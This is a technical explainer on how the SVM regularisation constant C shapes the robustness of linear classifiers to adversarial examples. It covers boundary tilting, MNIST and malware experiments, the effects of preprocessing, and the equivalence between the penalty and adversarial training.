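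The offset b can be useless even when the direction is good. In the balanced case, b has dropped out of the objective, so a range of offsets fits equally well, including some that put every example on the same side. The problem is worse with unequal classes. The multipliers αᵢ of the two classes must have equal sums, so those of the larger class cannot all equal C. Some of its examples therefore stay on the edge of the strip, at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. As C shrinks, that distance grows without limit and the boundary moves past the smaller class. Once C is below 1/(mD²), where m is now the size of the larger class, the SVM assigns every training example to the larger class.

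One extra example in one class is enough to cause this. Carmichael and Marron simulated classes of 51 and 50 examples in 100 dimensions and chose C by cross-validation. The average test error over 200 runs was 25.95 per cent. In the runs where one class consisted entirely of support vectors, they then kept the direction of w but moved the boundary halfway between the weighted centres of the two classes. This reduced the average error over all the runs to 24.80 per cent.

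### Large C: a worked example

When C is large, the weight vector w can grow longer, which narrows the margin. Most correctly classified examples then incur no loss, and training mainly reduces the remaining errors. Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary turns because it overfits noisy training points. A training set of four points is enough to show how this can happen.

The positive points are (1, 0) and (−0.2, 0.1), and the negative points are (−1, 0) and (0.2, −0.1). The first coordinate separates the two outer points widely but has the wrong sign for the two inner points. The second coordinate has the right sign for the inner points, though it ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1.

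The class means are (0.4, 0.05) and (−0.4, −0.05). When C is small, w = C × (1.6, 0.2). With b = 0, the point (1, 0) is 0.992 from the boundary, and both inner points are on the wrong side, 0.186 from it.

The hard-margin SVM must give both positive points a score of at least 1. The point (1, 0) requires a first weight of 1. The point (−0.2, 0.1) then scores −0.2 plus a tenth of the second weight, so the second weight must be 12. With w = (1, 12), whose length is √145, all four points lie 0.083 from the boundary. This is the widest possible margin, but the outer point is 12 times closer to the boundary than before. An attacker can move it from (1, 0) to the boundary at about (0.993, −0.083), which barely changes the informative first value.

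Between these extremes, the outer points lie on the edge of the strip, so the first weight stays at 1. The second weight comes entirely from the inner points and equals 0.2C.

| C | Weight vector w | Distance of (1, 0) | Inner points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 or less | C × (1.6, 0.2) | 0.992 | wrong side |
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | 0.981 | wrong side |
| 10 | (1, 2) | 0.447 | on the boundary |
| 30 | (1, 6) | 0.164 | right side |
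| 60 or more | (1, 12) | 0.083 | right side |

The steady growth of the second weight fits a general rule that Hastie, Rosset and colleagues proved in *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*. As C increases, the weights of any linear SVM change along straight segments, which bend whenever an example reaches or leaves the edge of the strip. Carmichael and Marron's thresholds for these four points are 0.25 and 72.5, so they are safe but somewhat conservative.

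The less the data vary along a direction, the larger the weight needed to use it and the closer the boundary comes to the other points. If the inner points in the example had second values of ±0.01 instead of ±0.1, separating them would take a second weight of 120, and (1, 0) would be 0.0083 from the boundary. Larger weights are also penalised more. The SVM would reach this hard-margin solution only at a C of 6,000, so a moderate penalty blocks the most damaging turns of the boundary first.

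All the points of each class end up at the same distance from the hard-margin boundary, a pattern statisticians call data piling. Carmichael and Marron proved that the hard-margin SVM always piles up its support vectors (the examples with nonzero αᵢ), and they warn that directions that produce data piling may be sensitive to small-scale noise.

### The deviation angle

The deviation angle δ, which Tanay and Griffin used in 2016, measures how far the boundary turns. The mean signed distance to the boundary is then ½‖x̄₊ − x̄₋‖ cos δ, and each class mean lies at that distance if the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means. In the four-point example, the means are 0.806 apart. The small-C boundary has δ = 0 and a mean signed distance of 0.403, while the hard-margin boundary has δ = 78 degrees and a mean signed distance of 0.083.

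They derived the angle from a more general measure of how strong a model's adversarial examples are. It starts by reflecting one class's mean in the boundary, which produces an input with the opposite score. If the reflection lands on the other class's mean, the strength is zero. If it lands almost where it started, a tiny change has reversed the score and the strength approaches a right angle. With r as the boundary's offset from the midpoint, in units of half the distance between the means, the strength is

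arctan( √(sin²δ + r²) / (cos δ ± r) ),

where the minus sign applies to the class nearer the boundary. (The published formulas have the two classes the wrong way round, although the derivation in the appendix is correct up to its last step.) At r = 0 the expression reduces to δ. An offset of 0.5 with no turn at all gives a strength of 45 degrees for the nearer class and 18 for the other, so the angle is a complete summary only when the boundary is well centred.

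A boundary can turn a long way without much effect on accuracy. Tanay and Griffin calculated the share of labels that change when the boundary turns towards a direction of low variance, for normally distributed data centred on the boundary. If the turn takes the angle between the boundary's original and final positions from α to β, measured from the position in which w ignores that direction, the share is

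(1/π) [arctan(s tan β) − arctan(s tan α)],

where s is the standard deviation of the data along the low-variance direction divided by that along the direction it replaces. In their example s is 0.001 and the angle goes from 10 to 90 per cent of a right angle. Only 0.2 per cent of labels change. If the low-variance direction is also perpendicular to the line between the class means, the mean distance falls by a factor of 6.3. The direction has to be very flat, however. With s = 0.1 the same turn would change 17 per cent of labels, and with s = 1 it would change 40 per cent.

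Labels do not change along a direction in which the data do not vary. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes how to plant a weakness in a classifier of MNIST 3s and 7s by adding weight along such a direction, for example on edge pixels that are always blank. The altered models performed the same on ordinary digits but became increasingly vulnerable. SVM training would never produce this flaw, because the coefficients αᵢyᵢ in w = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ sum to zero, so any value that is the same in every example cancels out. An SVM can therefore overfit only along directions in which the data vary at least a little.

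### Three types of adversarial example

Some turning of the boundary is useful, because the nearest centroid classifier is rarely the most accurate. Tanay and Griffin therefore sorted adversarial examples by the effect of the turn. They use as a reference the boundary with the lowest possible error rate or, if several tie, the one with the smallest deviation angle.

- Type 0 examples affect the nearest centroid classifier itself.
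- Type 1 examples affect classifiers that deviate from it by no more than the most accurate boundary does. The added sensitivity can be the price of better accuracy.
- Type 2 examples affect classifiers that deviate further. Some other flat boundary is at least as accurate and less sensitive, so the extra sensitivity buys nothing.

They attribute types 0 and 1 to the limits of flat boundaries and type 2 to overfitting. If they are right, a well-chosen C can remove type 2 examples but not the others. The next section shows how examples change from one type to another as C varies on MNIST.

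Whether a deviation is type 1 or type 2 can depend on whether the inner points in the four-point example are genuine. If they are, the boundary that deviates least while classifying every point correctly lies just beyond w = (1, 2), at 0.63 of a right angle, and smaller deviations are type 1. If the inner points are flukes that will not recur in new data, the nearest centroid classifier is already perfect and any deviation is type 2. The hard-margin boundary, at 0.87, is type 2 in both cases.

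### The half-black, half-white images again

Tanay and Griffin tested the account on their artificial images, whose right half is all black or all white. They replaced 5 per cent of the images in each class with pure noise. No classifier can do better than chance on the noise images, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5 per cent, which the nearest centroid classifier achieves.

| | Soft margin | Hard margin |
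|---|---|---|
| Training error | 2.2% | 0% |
| Deviation angle (share of a right angle) | 0.032 | 0.97 |
| Mean distance to the boundary, from the formula | 33.5 | about 1.6 |

The last row follows from the angles and the class means, which differ by 0.95 on each of the 5,000 pixels in the right half. A change of length 1.6 spread over all 10,000 pixels is 0.016 per pixel, or about four steps of an 8-bit image. Tanay and Griffin describe the hard-margin perturbation as barely perceptible and without meaningful pattern. Fitting the last 2.2 per cent of the training set reduced the mean distance by about 95 per cent, and the fit did not generalise to new noise images.

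The hard-margin SVM can classify the noise images almost independently of the clean ones. In a clean image, every pixel of the right half has the same value, so a pattern of weights that sums to zero over that half adds nothing to the score. Such patterns affect the scores of only the noise images, and with 5,000 pixels the SVM has many of them to use.

The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, since the clean images, the number of pixels and the linearity of the model were the same in both runs. It is weaker evidence of how often the mechanism operates in practice, because pure noise is an extreme kind of corruption. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) reports that mistakes by human labellers harm robustness less than the same rate of uniformly random label errors. The four-point example suggests that this may be because the boundary has to turn less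 to fit human mistakes, if people mostly mislabel ambiguous inputs. In that example, fitting a positive point far inside the negative region, at (−1, 0.1), would require a second weight of 20 instead of 12.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found label errors in MNIST and CIFAR and identified fitting these errors as one cause of adversarial vulnerability in deep networks. They also found that removing the noisy labels was not enough to make the networks robust.

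### Is the nearest centroid classifier the right standard?

The account assumes balanced classes, a well-centred boundary, Euclidean distance and a penalty on the weights of the original pixels. Its most questionable assumption is that the nearest centroid classifier is the least sensitive. Tanay and Griffin proved that the only flat boundary that can be free of adversarial examples in their strict sense, where each class is the mirror image of the other, is the nearest centroid boundary. They concede that this boundary can also have adversarial examples, and stipulate that it minimises them. It has the largest mean signed distance, but that does not guarantee high robust accuracy.

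Gaussian classes allow an exact test. Let the classes be equally common, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the data vary in each direction. For a boundary through the midpoint and a Euclidean budget ε, a formula given by Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, puts the robust accuracy at

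Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by ‖w‖ gives the mean distance minus the budget, divided by the standard deviation of the data along w. The nearest centroid classifier maximises the mean distance and ignores the spread, which does no harm if the spread is the same in every direction. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) proved that when the spread is equal in this way and the classes are balanced, the nearest centroid classifier has the highest ordinary accuracy and the highest robust accuracy of any classifier.

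The result can reverse when the spread is unequal. Suppose μ = (2, 1), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first value and 0.5 in the second. The most accurate boundary then has w proportional to Σ⁻¹μ = (0.5, 4), which is about 56° from the nearest centroid direction. The mean distance to this boundary is 1.24, compared with 2.24 for the nearest centroid boundary.

| Budget ε | Robust accuracy, nearest centroid | Robust accuracy, most accurate boundary |
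|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 91% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% |

Up to an attack budget of about 0.8, the boundary with the large deviation angle is more robust. Like the hard-margin SVM's boundary, it has turned towards a direction of low variance, but here that direction contains real information about the class. A large deviation angle is therefore a problem only when the boundary has turned to fit noise, or when the attacker's budget is large compared with the remaining distance to the boundary.

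Dan and colleagues also give the best boundary for each budget ε. It has w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the shift within the budget that brings the class means closest together relative to the spread. Under a Euclidean budget, w has the direction of Σ⁻¹μ when ε is zero and approaches the direction of μ as ε nears the length of μ. The nearest centroid classifier, which uses the direction μ, is therefore the right standard against very strong attackers but too strict against weak ones.

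Under a per-pixel limit, the nearest centroid classifier can be less robust than the best boundary even when the spread is equal in all directions. The best boundary in that case ignores every value where the attacker can erase the difference between the class means. In one of Dan and colleagues' simulations, the mean is 1.1 in one value and 0.1 in the other 49, every standard deviation is 1, and the attacker may change each value by 0.1. With the sum of the absolute weights replacing ‖w‖ in the budget term, the formula gives 84 per cent robust accuracy for a boundary that uses only the first value and 80 per cent for the nearest centroid classifier, a gap that more training data would not close.

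*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) gives the condition for the two boundaries to coincide under a per-pixel limit. When the spread is equal and independent, every value that differs between the class means must differ by the same amount. The class means of the half-black, half-white images meet this condition, but the average 3 and the average 7 do not.

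## What happened when the penalty was varied in experiments?

In 2016 Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs to tell MNIST 3s from 7s at seven values of C, from 10⁻⁵ to 10. The deviation angle rose from 0.048 of a right angle at the smallest C to 0.92 at the largest, so the boundary with the weakest penalty (the largest C) was almost perpendicular to that of the nearest centroid classifier. Later experiments with other digits, another loss function and Android malware mostly showed that a stronger penalty makes a linear model harder to fool. An experiment on malicious documents showed no such benefit, and some common ways of preprocessing images remove the benefit.

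### Seven values of C on 3s and 7s

The training error fell as C grew and was close to zero from C = 0.1 upwards. The test error was lowest at C = 0.01 and rose again at larger values, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

The weight vectors, displayed as images, also changed with C. At C = 10⁻⁵ they looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. Between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² they showed other broad, smooth patterns, and from 0.1 upwards they looked like random noise.

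To find out which directions the boundary was turning towards, Tanay and Griffin removed the part of each weight vector that lay along the nearest centroid direction. They sorted the remaining 783 directions by how much the training images vary along them, into 27 groups of 29. Up to C = 0.01, most of the remaining weight was in directions of high variance. From 0.1 upwards, directions of low variance increasingly dominated. The last five groups, where the images hardly vary, never received any weight. At C = 0.01, the most accurate setting, the weight in each group closely followed the spread of the data. This is good evidence for the mechanism described in the previous section, because it shows which directions the boundary turned towards as well as how far it turned.

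If the boundary passes midway between the class means, the distance from each mean to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the deviation angle. The cosine is 0.997 at the smallest C and 0.125 at the largest, so the mean distance fell about eightfold, a figure calculated from the published angles rather than measured. Tanay and Griffin describe the angle as rising almost linearly with the logarithm of C, so a straight line between the two ends gives rough angles for intermediate values of C.

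| C | Deviation angle (share of a right angle) | Mean distance (share of the maximum) | Appearance of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.048 | 1.00 | average 3 minus average 7 |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 0.19 | about 0.95 | broad patterns |
| 10⁻³ | about 0.34 | about 0.86 | broad patterns |
| 10⁻² (lowest test error) | about 0.48 | about 0.72 | broad patterns |
| 10⁻¹ | about 0.63 | about 0.55 | noise |
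| 1 | about 0.77 | about 0.35 | noise |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.13 | noise |

On these estimates, raising C a thousandfold from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² reduces the mean distance by about a quarter and improves accuracy. Another thousandfold increase reduces the remaining distance by more than four fifths and makes accuracy worse. Tanay and Griffin therefore class the adversarial examples at C = 10⁻⁵ as type 0, those from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² as type 1, and those from 0.1 upwards as type 2, the kind that brings no gain in accuracy.

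They noticed that the perturbations at large C resemble those that fool deep networks, as both are faint and have no visible meaning. They suggested that deep networks might suffer from a curved version of the same overfitting, an idea discussed in a later section.

### All 45 pairs of digits

A single pair of digits could be unusual, so in 2018 Tanay and Griffin repeated the experiment on all 45 pairs. They used 3,000 training images per class and 81 penalties per pair, training 3,645 SVMs in total. Each SVM minimised the average hinge loss plus λ‖w‖², with λ between 10⁻¹ and 10⁷. With 6,000 training images per pair, a given λ is equivalent to C = 1/(12,000λ). If the pixels ran from 0 to 255, as in the paper's neural network experiment, the range of λ corresponds to C between about 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 54 on pixels from 0 to 1, which would cover all seven earlier settings.

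This time they plotted the signed distances as well as the angle. The mean signed distance was largest when λ was large, and the training error was smallest when λ was small, so they called maximising the distance and minimising the error conflicting goals. The test error was again lowest at an intermediate λ. For scale, a boundary in the paper's opening illustration has a training error of 2.6 per cent and a mean signed distance of 1.5.

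A weak penalty did more damage when the two digits were hard to separate. Tanay and Griffin contrast 7s and 9s, where the boundary turned almost a full right angle, with 0s and 1s, where it did not. This fits the mechanism's prediction that if few training images lie on the wrong side of the nearest centroid boundary, the SVM's boundary should not turn far from it, even when C is very large.

With very strong penalties, some SVMs had high training and test errors, for example those for 1s and 8s at λ = 10⁷. Their direction was good, but the bias b was badly adjusted, which the mean signed distance does not reflect. Choosing λ by mean signed distance alone could therefore produce an inaccurate classifier.

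### Logistic regression at four image sizes

Megyeri and colleagues varied the penalty on logistic regression, whose loss never reaches zero, however far an example is from the boundary. They trained on the resized 3s and 7s described earlier, using ten penalty coefficients from 0 to 1 at each of the four sizes. At every size, the distance to the boundary kept growing up to the largest coefficient, while accuracy tended to fall. All the plotted accuracies lie between 94.5 and 99.5 per cent, so accuracy fell by at most five percentage points.

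The conflict between accuracy and robustness nearly disappeared on the artificial data, which consists of two Gaussian clouds whose centres differ in every value. The models came close to the best possible accuracy and distance at almost every setting. Megyeri and colleagues attribute this to the lack of noisy examples and the wide gap between the clouds in high dimensions. The clouds also have the same spread in every direction, so the nearest centroid direction is best for both accuracy and robustness, as the previous section explained. The trade-off on digits therefore comes from the data, not from linear models in general.

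They also recorded accuracy and distance during training. In every case, accuracy levelled off well before distance did. The gap was widest for the Gaussian clouds with a weak penalty, because once a wide margin separates the classes, the loss is almost zero and gives the solver little information for adjusting the boundary further. A solver that stops when accuracy stops improving can therefore return a boundary closer to the data than the fully trained one. For this reason, Megyeri and colleagues compared a common stopping threshold, 10⁻⁴, with one of 10⁻¹⁰.

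Without a penalty, the distance on the digits rose to a peak during training and then fell as the weights kept growing, so training past the peak did harm. Stopping at the peak would have been a form of regularisation, but the accuracy curve does not show where the peak is.

### Why tuning on accuracy picks too weak a penalty

C is usually chosen by cross-validation, which counts an image just on the correct side of the boundary the same as one far from it. Turning the weight vector towards a direction of low variance changes few predicted labels, so accuracy near its peak can be almost flat while the images' distance from the boundary falls steeply.

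In the table above, raising C from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the mean distance by roughly another quarter. The MNIST test set contains 2,038 images of 3s and 7s, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in test error is two images. A few hard-to-classify digits could therefore determine which setting has the lower test error.

Tuning the penalty for accuracy tends to leave it too weak to maximise mean distance. On the digits, mean distance grew all the way to the strongest penalty, while accuracy peaked earlier. Tuning for accuracy therefore usually chose a much weaker penalty than distance would have favoured, and never a stronger one. Megyeri and colleagues warn that researchers typically overlook this when they set such parameters.

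How far the penalty falls short depends on the attacker's budget. If the budget is tiny, the most accurate boundary may also be the most robust, as with the unequal Gaussian classes in the previous section. A better criterion is robust accuracy on held-out images at the relevant budget, which is also sensitive to a badly placed b.

An experiment with other penalties gives an idea of how much ordinary accuracy can fail to show. In *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, Olfat and Aswani (2018) trained linear SVMs on a tenth of the MNIST 0s and 1s, chose all the settings by cross-validation and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. One version penalised the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares. Another kept the squared penalty and added a reward for a high average score y(w·x + b). With balanced classes, this reward depends only on the component of w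 along the line between the class means, so it pulls w back towards the nearest-centroid direction.

| Penalty | Accuracy at perturbation size 0.01 | At 0.2 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights | 94.0% | 93.8% | 92.1% |
| Absolute weights | 99.7% | 99.5% | 71.4% |
| Squared weights plus average-score reward | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.3% |

The last two models differ by 0.1 percentage points at the smallest perturbation and by 27 percentage points at the largest. Cross-validation on clean images could not have distinguished between them.

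The top row is less trustworthy. Its accuracy of 94 per cent is surprisingly low for 0s and 1s, which are among the easiest digits to separate, and every other method exceeded 99 per cent. Cross-validation may have chosen a poor penalty, or b may have been badly placed. The evidence for the added reward is therefore weaker than the gap between the top and bottom rows suggests.

Olfat and Aswani also construct a case in which the reward improves both accuracy and distance from the decision boundary. Half the positive points are at (10, 0) and the rest are split between (1, 2) and (1, −2), with the negative points as mirror images. If the training sample includes (1, 2) but not (1, −2), the hard-margin SVM chooses w in the direction (1, 2) and misclassifies every new point at (1, −2). With the reward, w can take the direction (11, 2), which classifies all the points correctly. The distance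 of (10, 0) from the boundary rises from 4.5 to 9.8, though that of (1, 2) falls from 2.2 to 1.3. Such a sample becomes unlikely as the training set grows, so the example applies mainly to small data sets.

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) reports experiments that varied λ, the strength of the penalty on the absolute values of the weights, in linear classifiers for all ten digits. The classifiers were trained on images that an attacker had already altered within a per-pixel limit. Over ten runs, a larger λ reduced the difference between the error rates under attack on training images and on new images. A smaller gap means less overfitting, but it doesn't guarantee fewer errors, since a model that ignores its input has no gap but classifies poorly.

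### Attacks on models with weak and strong penalties

The results so far, for 3s and 7s, are angles and distances, whereas *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) compares error rates under attack. It trained linear SVMs with C = 100 and C = 0.01, values chosen to give similar accuracy on unaltered inputs, to tell MNIST 8s from 9s. Each of the ten repetitions used 5,900 training images and 1,000 test images. When the attack could move an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the SVM with the stronger penalty (C = 0.01) made significantly fewer errors (p < 0.01). The significance test uses only which model did worse in each repetition. Nine out of ten would have given p = 0.02, so the SVM with C = 100 must have done worse in all ten.

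The same two settings gave the same result on Android malware. Each app was a list of 5,000 features, such as permissions, marked as present or absent, and the attacker could add features but not remove them. With up to five additions, the SVM with C = 100 again did worse in every repetition.

The paper attributes the difference to the size of the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as the input changes. For a linear SVM this cannot be the whole explanation, because the gradient of the score is w, and the length of w alone does not make a model fragile. A long w is more likely a sign that the boundary has turned to fit difficult examples. The paper also warns against comparing gradients across different kinds of model, because the logistic regression with the weaker penalty had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to fool.

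A strong penalty on the substitute model can also help an attacker who has no access to the target and must train a substitute. On the digits, perturbations computed on SVMs with C = 0.01 fooled other models more often than those computed on SVMs with C = 100. A likely reason is that the class means differ little between training sets, whereas the few difficult examples that rotate the boundary at a large C can differ a lot.

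In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), Biggio, Corona and colleagues found no benefit from a stronger penalty. They trained linear SVMs to detect malicious documents from counts of certain elements in each file. The attacker could only increase these counts, and the budget limited the total number of additions. A few additions were nearly always enough to evade detection, whatever the value of C.

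The type of limit on the attacker probably explains much of this. When the total change is limited, the attacker does best to change only the feature with the most useful weight. The distance to the boundary is then the score divided by that weight, not by ‖w‖. Here the features were counts, so the attacker could keep increasing the same one up to a cap. In the Android experiment each feature was either present or absent, so the attacker could change it only once before moving to one with a smaller weight. A strong squared penalty tends to spread the weight over many features, which makes evasion harder in the Android setting but may do little when changing one feature is enough. The two experiments also used different data and training set sizes, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

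### Preprocessing can cancel the penalty

The penalty applies to the weights on the SVM's inputs, which are often not the original pixels. Tanay and Griffin trained two more SVMs on the 3s and 7s, each with a different standard preprocessing step. Pixelwise normalisation rescales each pixel so that all pixels vary equally. PCA whitening does the same for the principal directions of the data, which are combinations of pixels. They chose C for the best accuracy in both cases and converted the weights back to the original pixels.

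| | Test error | Deviation angle (share of a right angle) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise normalisation | 1.2% | 0.95 |
| PCA whitening | 1.5% | 1.00 |

Both SVMs were slightly more accurate than any trained on the raw pixels, and both deviated further than the raw-pixel SVM with C = 10. At an angle of 0.95, the mean distance is 8 per cent of its maximum, compared with roughly 72 per cent for the accuracy-tuned SVM on raw pixels.

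After normalisation, a few pixels near the edge of the image dominated the weights. These pixels are almost always blank, so their variance is tiny and rescaling greatly magnifies them. An attacker could change the predicted label by altering pixels that are not part of the digit.

Rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening rescaled these directions so much that they dominated the classifier. An image and its adversarial counterpart were only about 10⁻¹⁸ apart. Double-precision arithmetic cannot represent so small a change to a pixel with a value near 1, so the figure reflects a numerical breakdown more than a practical attack. Tanay and Griffin point out that applying a minimum variance threshold before rescaling would avoid the problem. The SVM still performed very well on ordinary digits, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed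 the fault.

A smaller C does not necessarily help. If preprocessing multiplies the second value by 10 in the four-point example of the previous section, the inner points become (−0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1). The smallest C then gives the nearest centroid direction of the rescaled data, (1.6, 2). In the original units this is (1.6, 20), because a change in the second value now counts ten times as much. The point (1, 0) is then only 0.08 from the boundary, compared with 0.992 without the rescaling. The rescaling does not change the hard-margin boundary, which is also about 0.08 from that point. The boundaries for values of C in between are about as close, so strengthening the penalty no longer helps.

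Rescaling some directions more than others causes the problem, because it lets the SVM use low-variance directions with a smaller regularisation penalty. The common advice to standardise every feature before training can therefore make a linear SVM on images more accurate but also much more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### CIFAR-10

No one appears to have published a sweep of C for linear SVMs on CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues varied the kernel but not the penalty in their experiments on that dataset.

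The digit results don't settle what such a sweep would find. The analysis by Fawzi and colleagues predicts low robustness for linear classifiers on these photographs because the class means are close together, so even the best penalty might leave the images near the boundary. A weak penalty could still reduce robustness proportionally more than it does on digits. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, so most of the variance lies in coarse patterns, and thousands of fine-grained directions have little but some variance. On MNIST, a boundary with a large C turned towards low-variance directions like these.

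## Is choosing the penalty the same as training against an attacker?

Adversarial training fits a model to the worst perturbation of each example within a fixed budget. For a linear SVM and an attacker limited by Euclidean distance, it produces the same boundaries as the soft-margin penalty, and each budget corresponds to a value of C. The boundaries differ when the attacker is limited in another way, such as by a maximum change per pixel.

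### One budget for the whole training set

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved the first exact link between the SVM's penalty and an attacker. Their attacker may move every training example, but the lengths of all the moves together must not exceed c. The attacker tries to make the total hinge loss as large as possible, and training looks for the w and b that keep this worst case as small as possible. If no flat boundary separates the classes, this is the same problem as minimising

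c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

The proof finds the most the attacker can add to the total loss for any fixed w and b. Moving an example by a distance d lowers y(w·x + b) by at most d‖w‖, so its hinge loss rises by at most d‖w‖. The total loss therefore rises by at most c‖w‖, however the attacker divides the budget c. The attacker can reach this limit because the classes are not separable, which means at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary. Its loss is already positive, so using the whole budget on it adds exactly c‖w‖.

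The usual objective contains ½‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖, but this only changes which setting gives which solution. Comparing the slopes of the two penalties shows that an SVM trained with a given C solves the problem above with c = ‖w‖/C, where ‖w‖ is the length of the trained weight vector.

If the classes are separable, every example may lie so far outside the margin strip that part of the attacker's budget has no effect, and c‖w‖ is then only an upper bound on the damage. The two problems still have the same minimum as long as c is at least the hard margin. If c is smaller, a long enough w brings the worst-case loss to zero, and the attacker places no further constraint on training.

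Most earlier research on robust classification gave each example its own budget. Xu and colleagues considered this too conservative, because it allows m examples to move by m times as much in total, all in the worst direction at once. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) points out that most of the earlier methods also started from an SVM that already had a penalty, so they could not show where the penalty came from. The shared budget is a sensible model of noise, which rarely hits every example in the worst direction, but a poor model of an attacker at test time, who can alter each input without limiting how much the others can be altered.

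The theorem helps explain why preprocessing can cancel the protection that a small C gives. Xu and colleagues note that rescaling the features amounts to assuming noise of a different size in each one. After pixelwise normalisation, the penalty guards against an attacker who changes each pixel in proportion to how much it usually varies. Such an attacker would hardly change the blank pixels at the edge of a digit, but a real attacker has no reason to leave them alone.

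### A budget for each example

In adversarial training, the attacker may move each example by up to ε. The worst change lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖ if the limit is Euclidean. For other limits it lowers it by ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm, defined as the largest value of w·r over all changes r of size 1. The hinge loss never decreases as y(w·x + b) falls, so the worst-case loss of an example is

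max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖*).

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result for convex losses. Training does not require a search for an attack, and the problem remains convex, unlike adversarial training of a deep network.

The penalty is now inside the hinge, so it affects some examples and not others. Take w = (1, 2), b = 0 and ε = 0.5, which makes ε‖w‖ about 1.12, and three examples of the positive class:

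| Score | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| −1 | 2 | 3.12 | 1.12 |

With three separate budgets that add up to 1.5, the attacker raises the total loss by 1.74. An attacker with a shared budget of 1.5 would use it all on the third example and raise the loss by 3.35. The separate budgets raise the loss less because the first example's whole budget and part of the second's have no effect on it.

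This looks like a different kind of regularisation, but for a Euclidean attacker it leads to the same boundaries. Let s = 1 + ε‖w‖. The worst-case loss is then max(0, s − y(w·x + b)), which is s times the ordinary hinge loss for the weights w/s and the offset b/s. Dividing w and b by s does not move the boundary. After this rescaling, the conditions for a minimum are those of an ordinary SVM: the weight vector is a multiple of Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ, where βᵢ is 1 for examples inside the strip, 0 for those outside it and something in between for those on its edge. Every budget that leaves w different from zero therefore gives the boundary of an ordinary SVM for some C. In the other direction, an SVM trained with a given C has the boundary that adversarial training would produce with

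ε = c / Σ βᵢ, where c = ‖w‖/C.

In other words, ε is the shared budget divided by the number of examples that hold up the boundary, with those on the edge of the strip counted in part. The four-point example, with (1, 0) and (−0.2, 0.1) in one class and their mirror images in the other, gives these values:

| C | Shared budget c | Budget per example ε | Distance of (1, 0) from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
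| 0.625 | 1.61 | 0.403 | 0.992 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.300 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.224 | 0.0894 | 0.447 |
| 30 | 0.203 | 0.0833 | 0.164 |
| 60 | 0.201 | 0.0830 | 0.083 |

The largest useful budget, 0.403, is half the distance between the class means. Beyond it, the attacker can make the means coincide, and training returns w = 0. The smallest useful budget, 0.083, is the hard margin. Any smaller budget leaves the direction of the hard-margin boundary unchanged, so it does not help the point (1, 0). Olfat and Aswani prove the same for the data set they constructed to show the benefit of rewarding a high average score. When their sample contains (1, 2) but not (1, −2), the hard margin is √5, and adversarial training with any smaller budget performs exactly like the standard SVM.

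Tuning C can therefore replace Euclidean adversarial training of a linear SVM, and it requires only an ordinary SVM solver. However, ε is easier to interpret because it is a distance in the units of the input, whereas the C for a given boundary depends on both the number of examples and their scale. If every training example appears twice, C has to be halved to keep the same boundary, while ε stays the same.

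Even when the setting is expressed as a budget, ε, it still has to be chosen. Cross-validation on unaltered images would favour too small an ε for the same reason that it favours too large a C. The best training budget is also not always the one expected at test time. In the regression experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues, the two sometimes differed.

### Matching the norm to the attack

With a limit of ε on the change to each pixel, the term inside the hinge is ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The rescaling argument still removes the factor s, but it leaves an SVM that penalises ‖w‖₁. In general, no choice of C in the standard objective reproduces this SVM.

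The difference is easiest to see in the robust SVM that Feng and Paudice (2026) define in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. It has no offset b and minimises ½‖w‖² subject to y w·x − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every example. With a single positive example x = (0.9, 0.3, 0.05) and ε = 0.1, the solution points along (0.8, 0.2, 0). The first two values each shrink by 0.1, and the third becomes zero because the attacker can reverse its sign. The ordinary hard-margin solution points along x, so it gives some weight to all three features.

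For a data set with two positive examples, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), no choice of C makes up for this. With ε = 0.25, the robust SVM gives no weight to the second feature, so its direction is (1, 0). An ordinary SVM without an offset gives the second feature between half and three quarters as much weight as the first, for any C.

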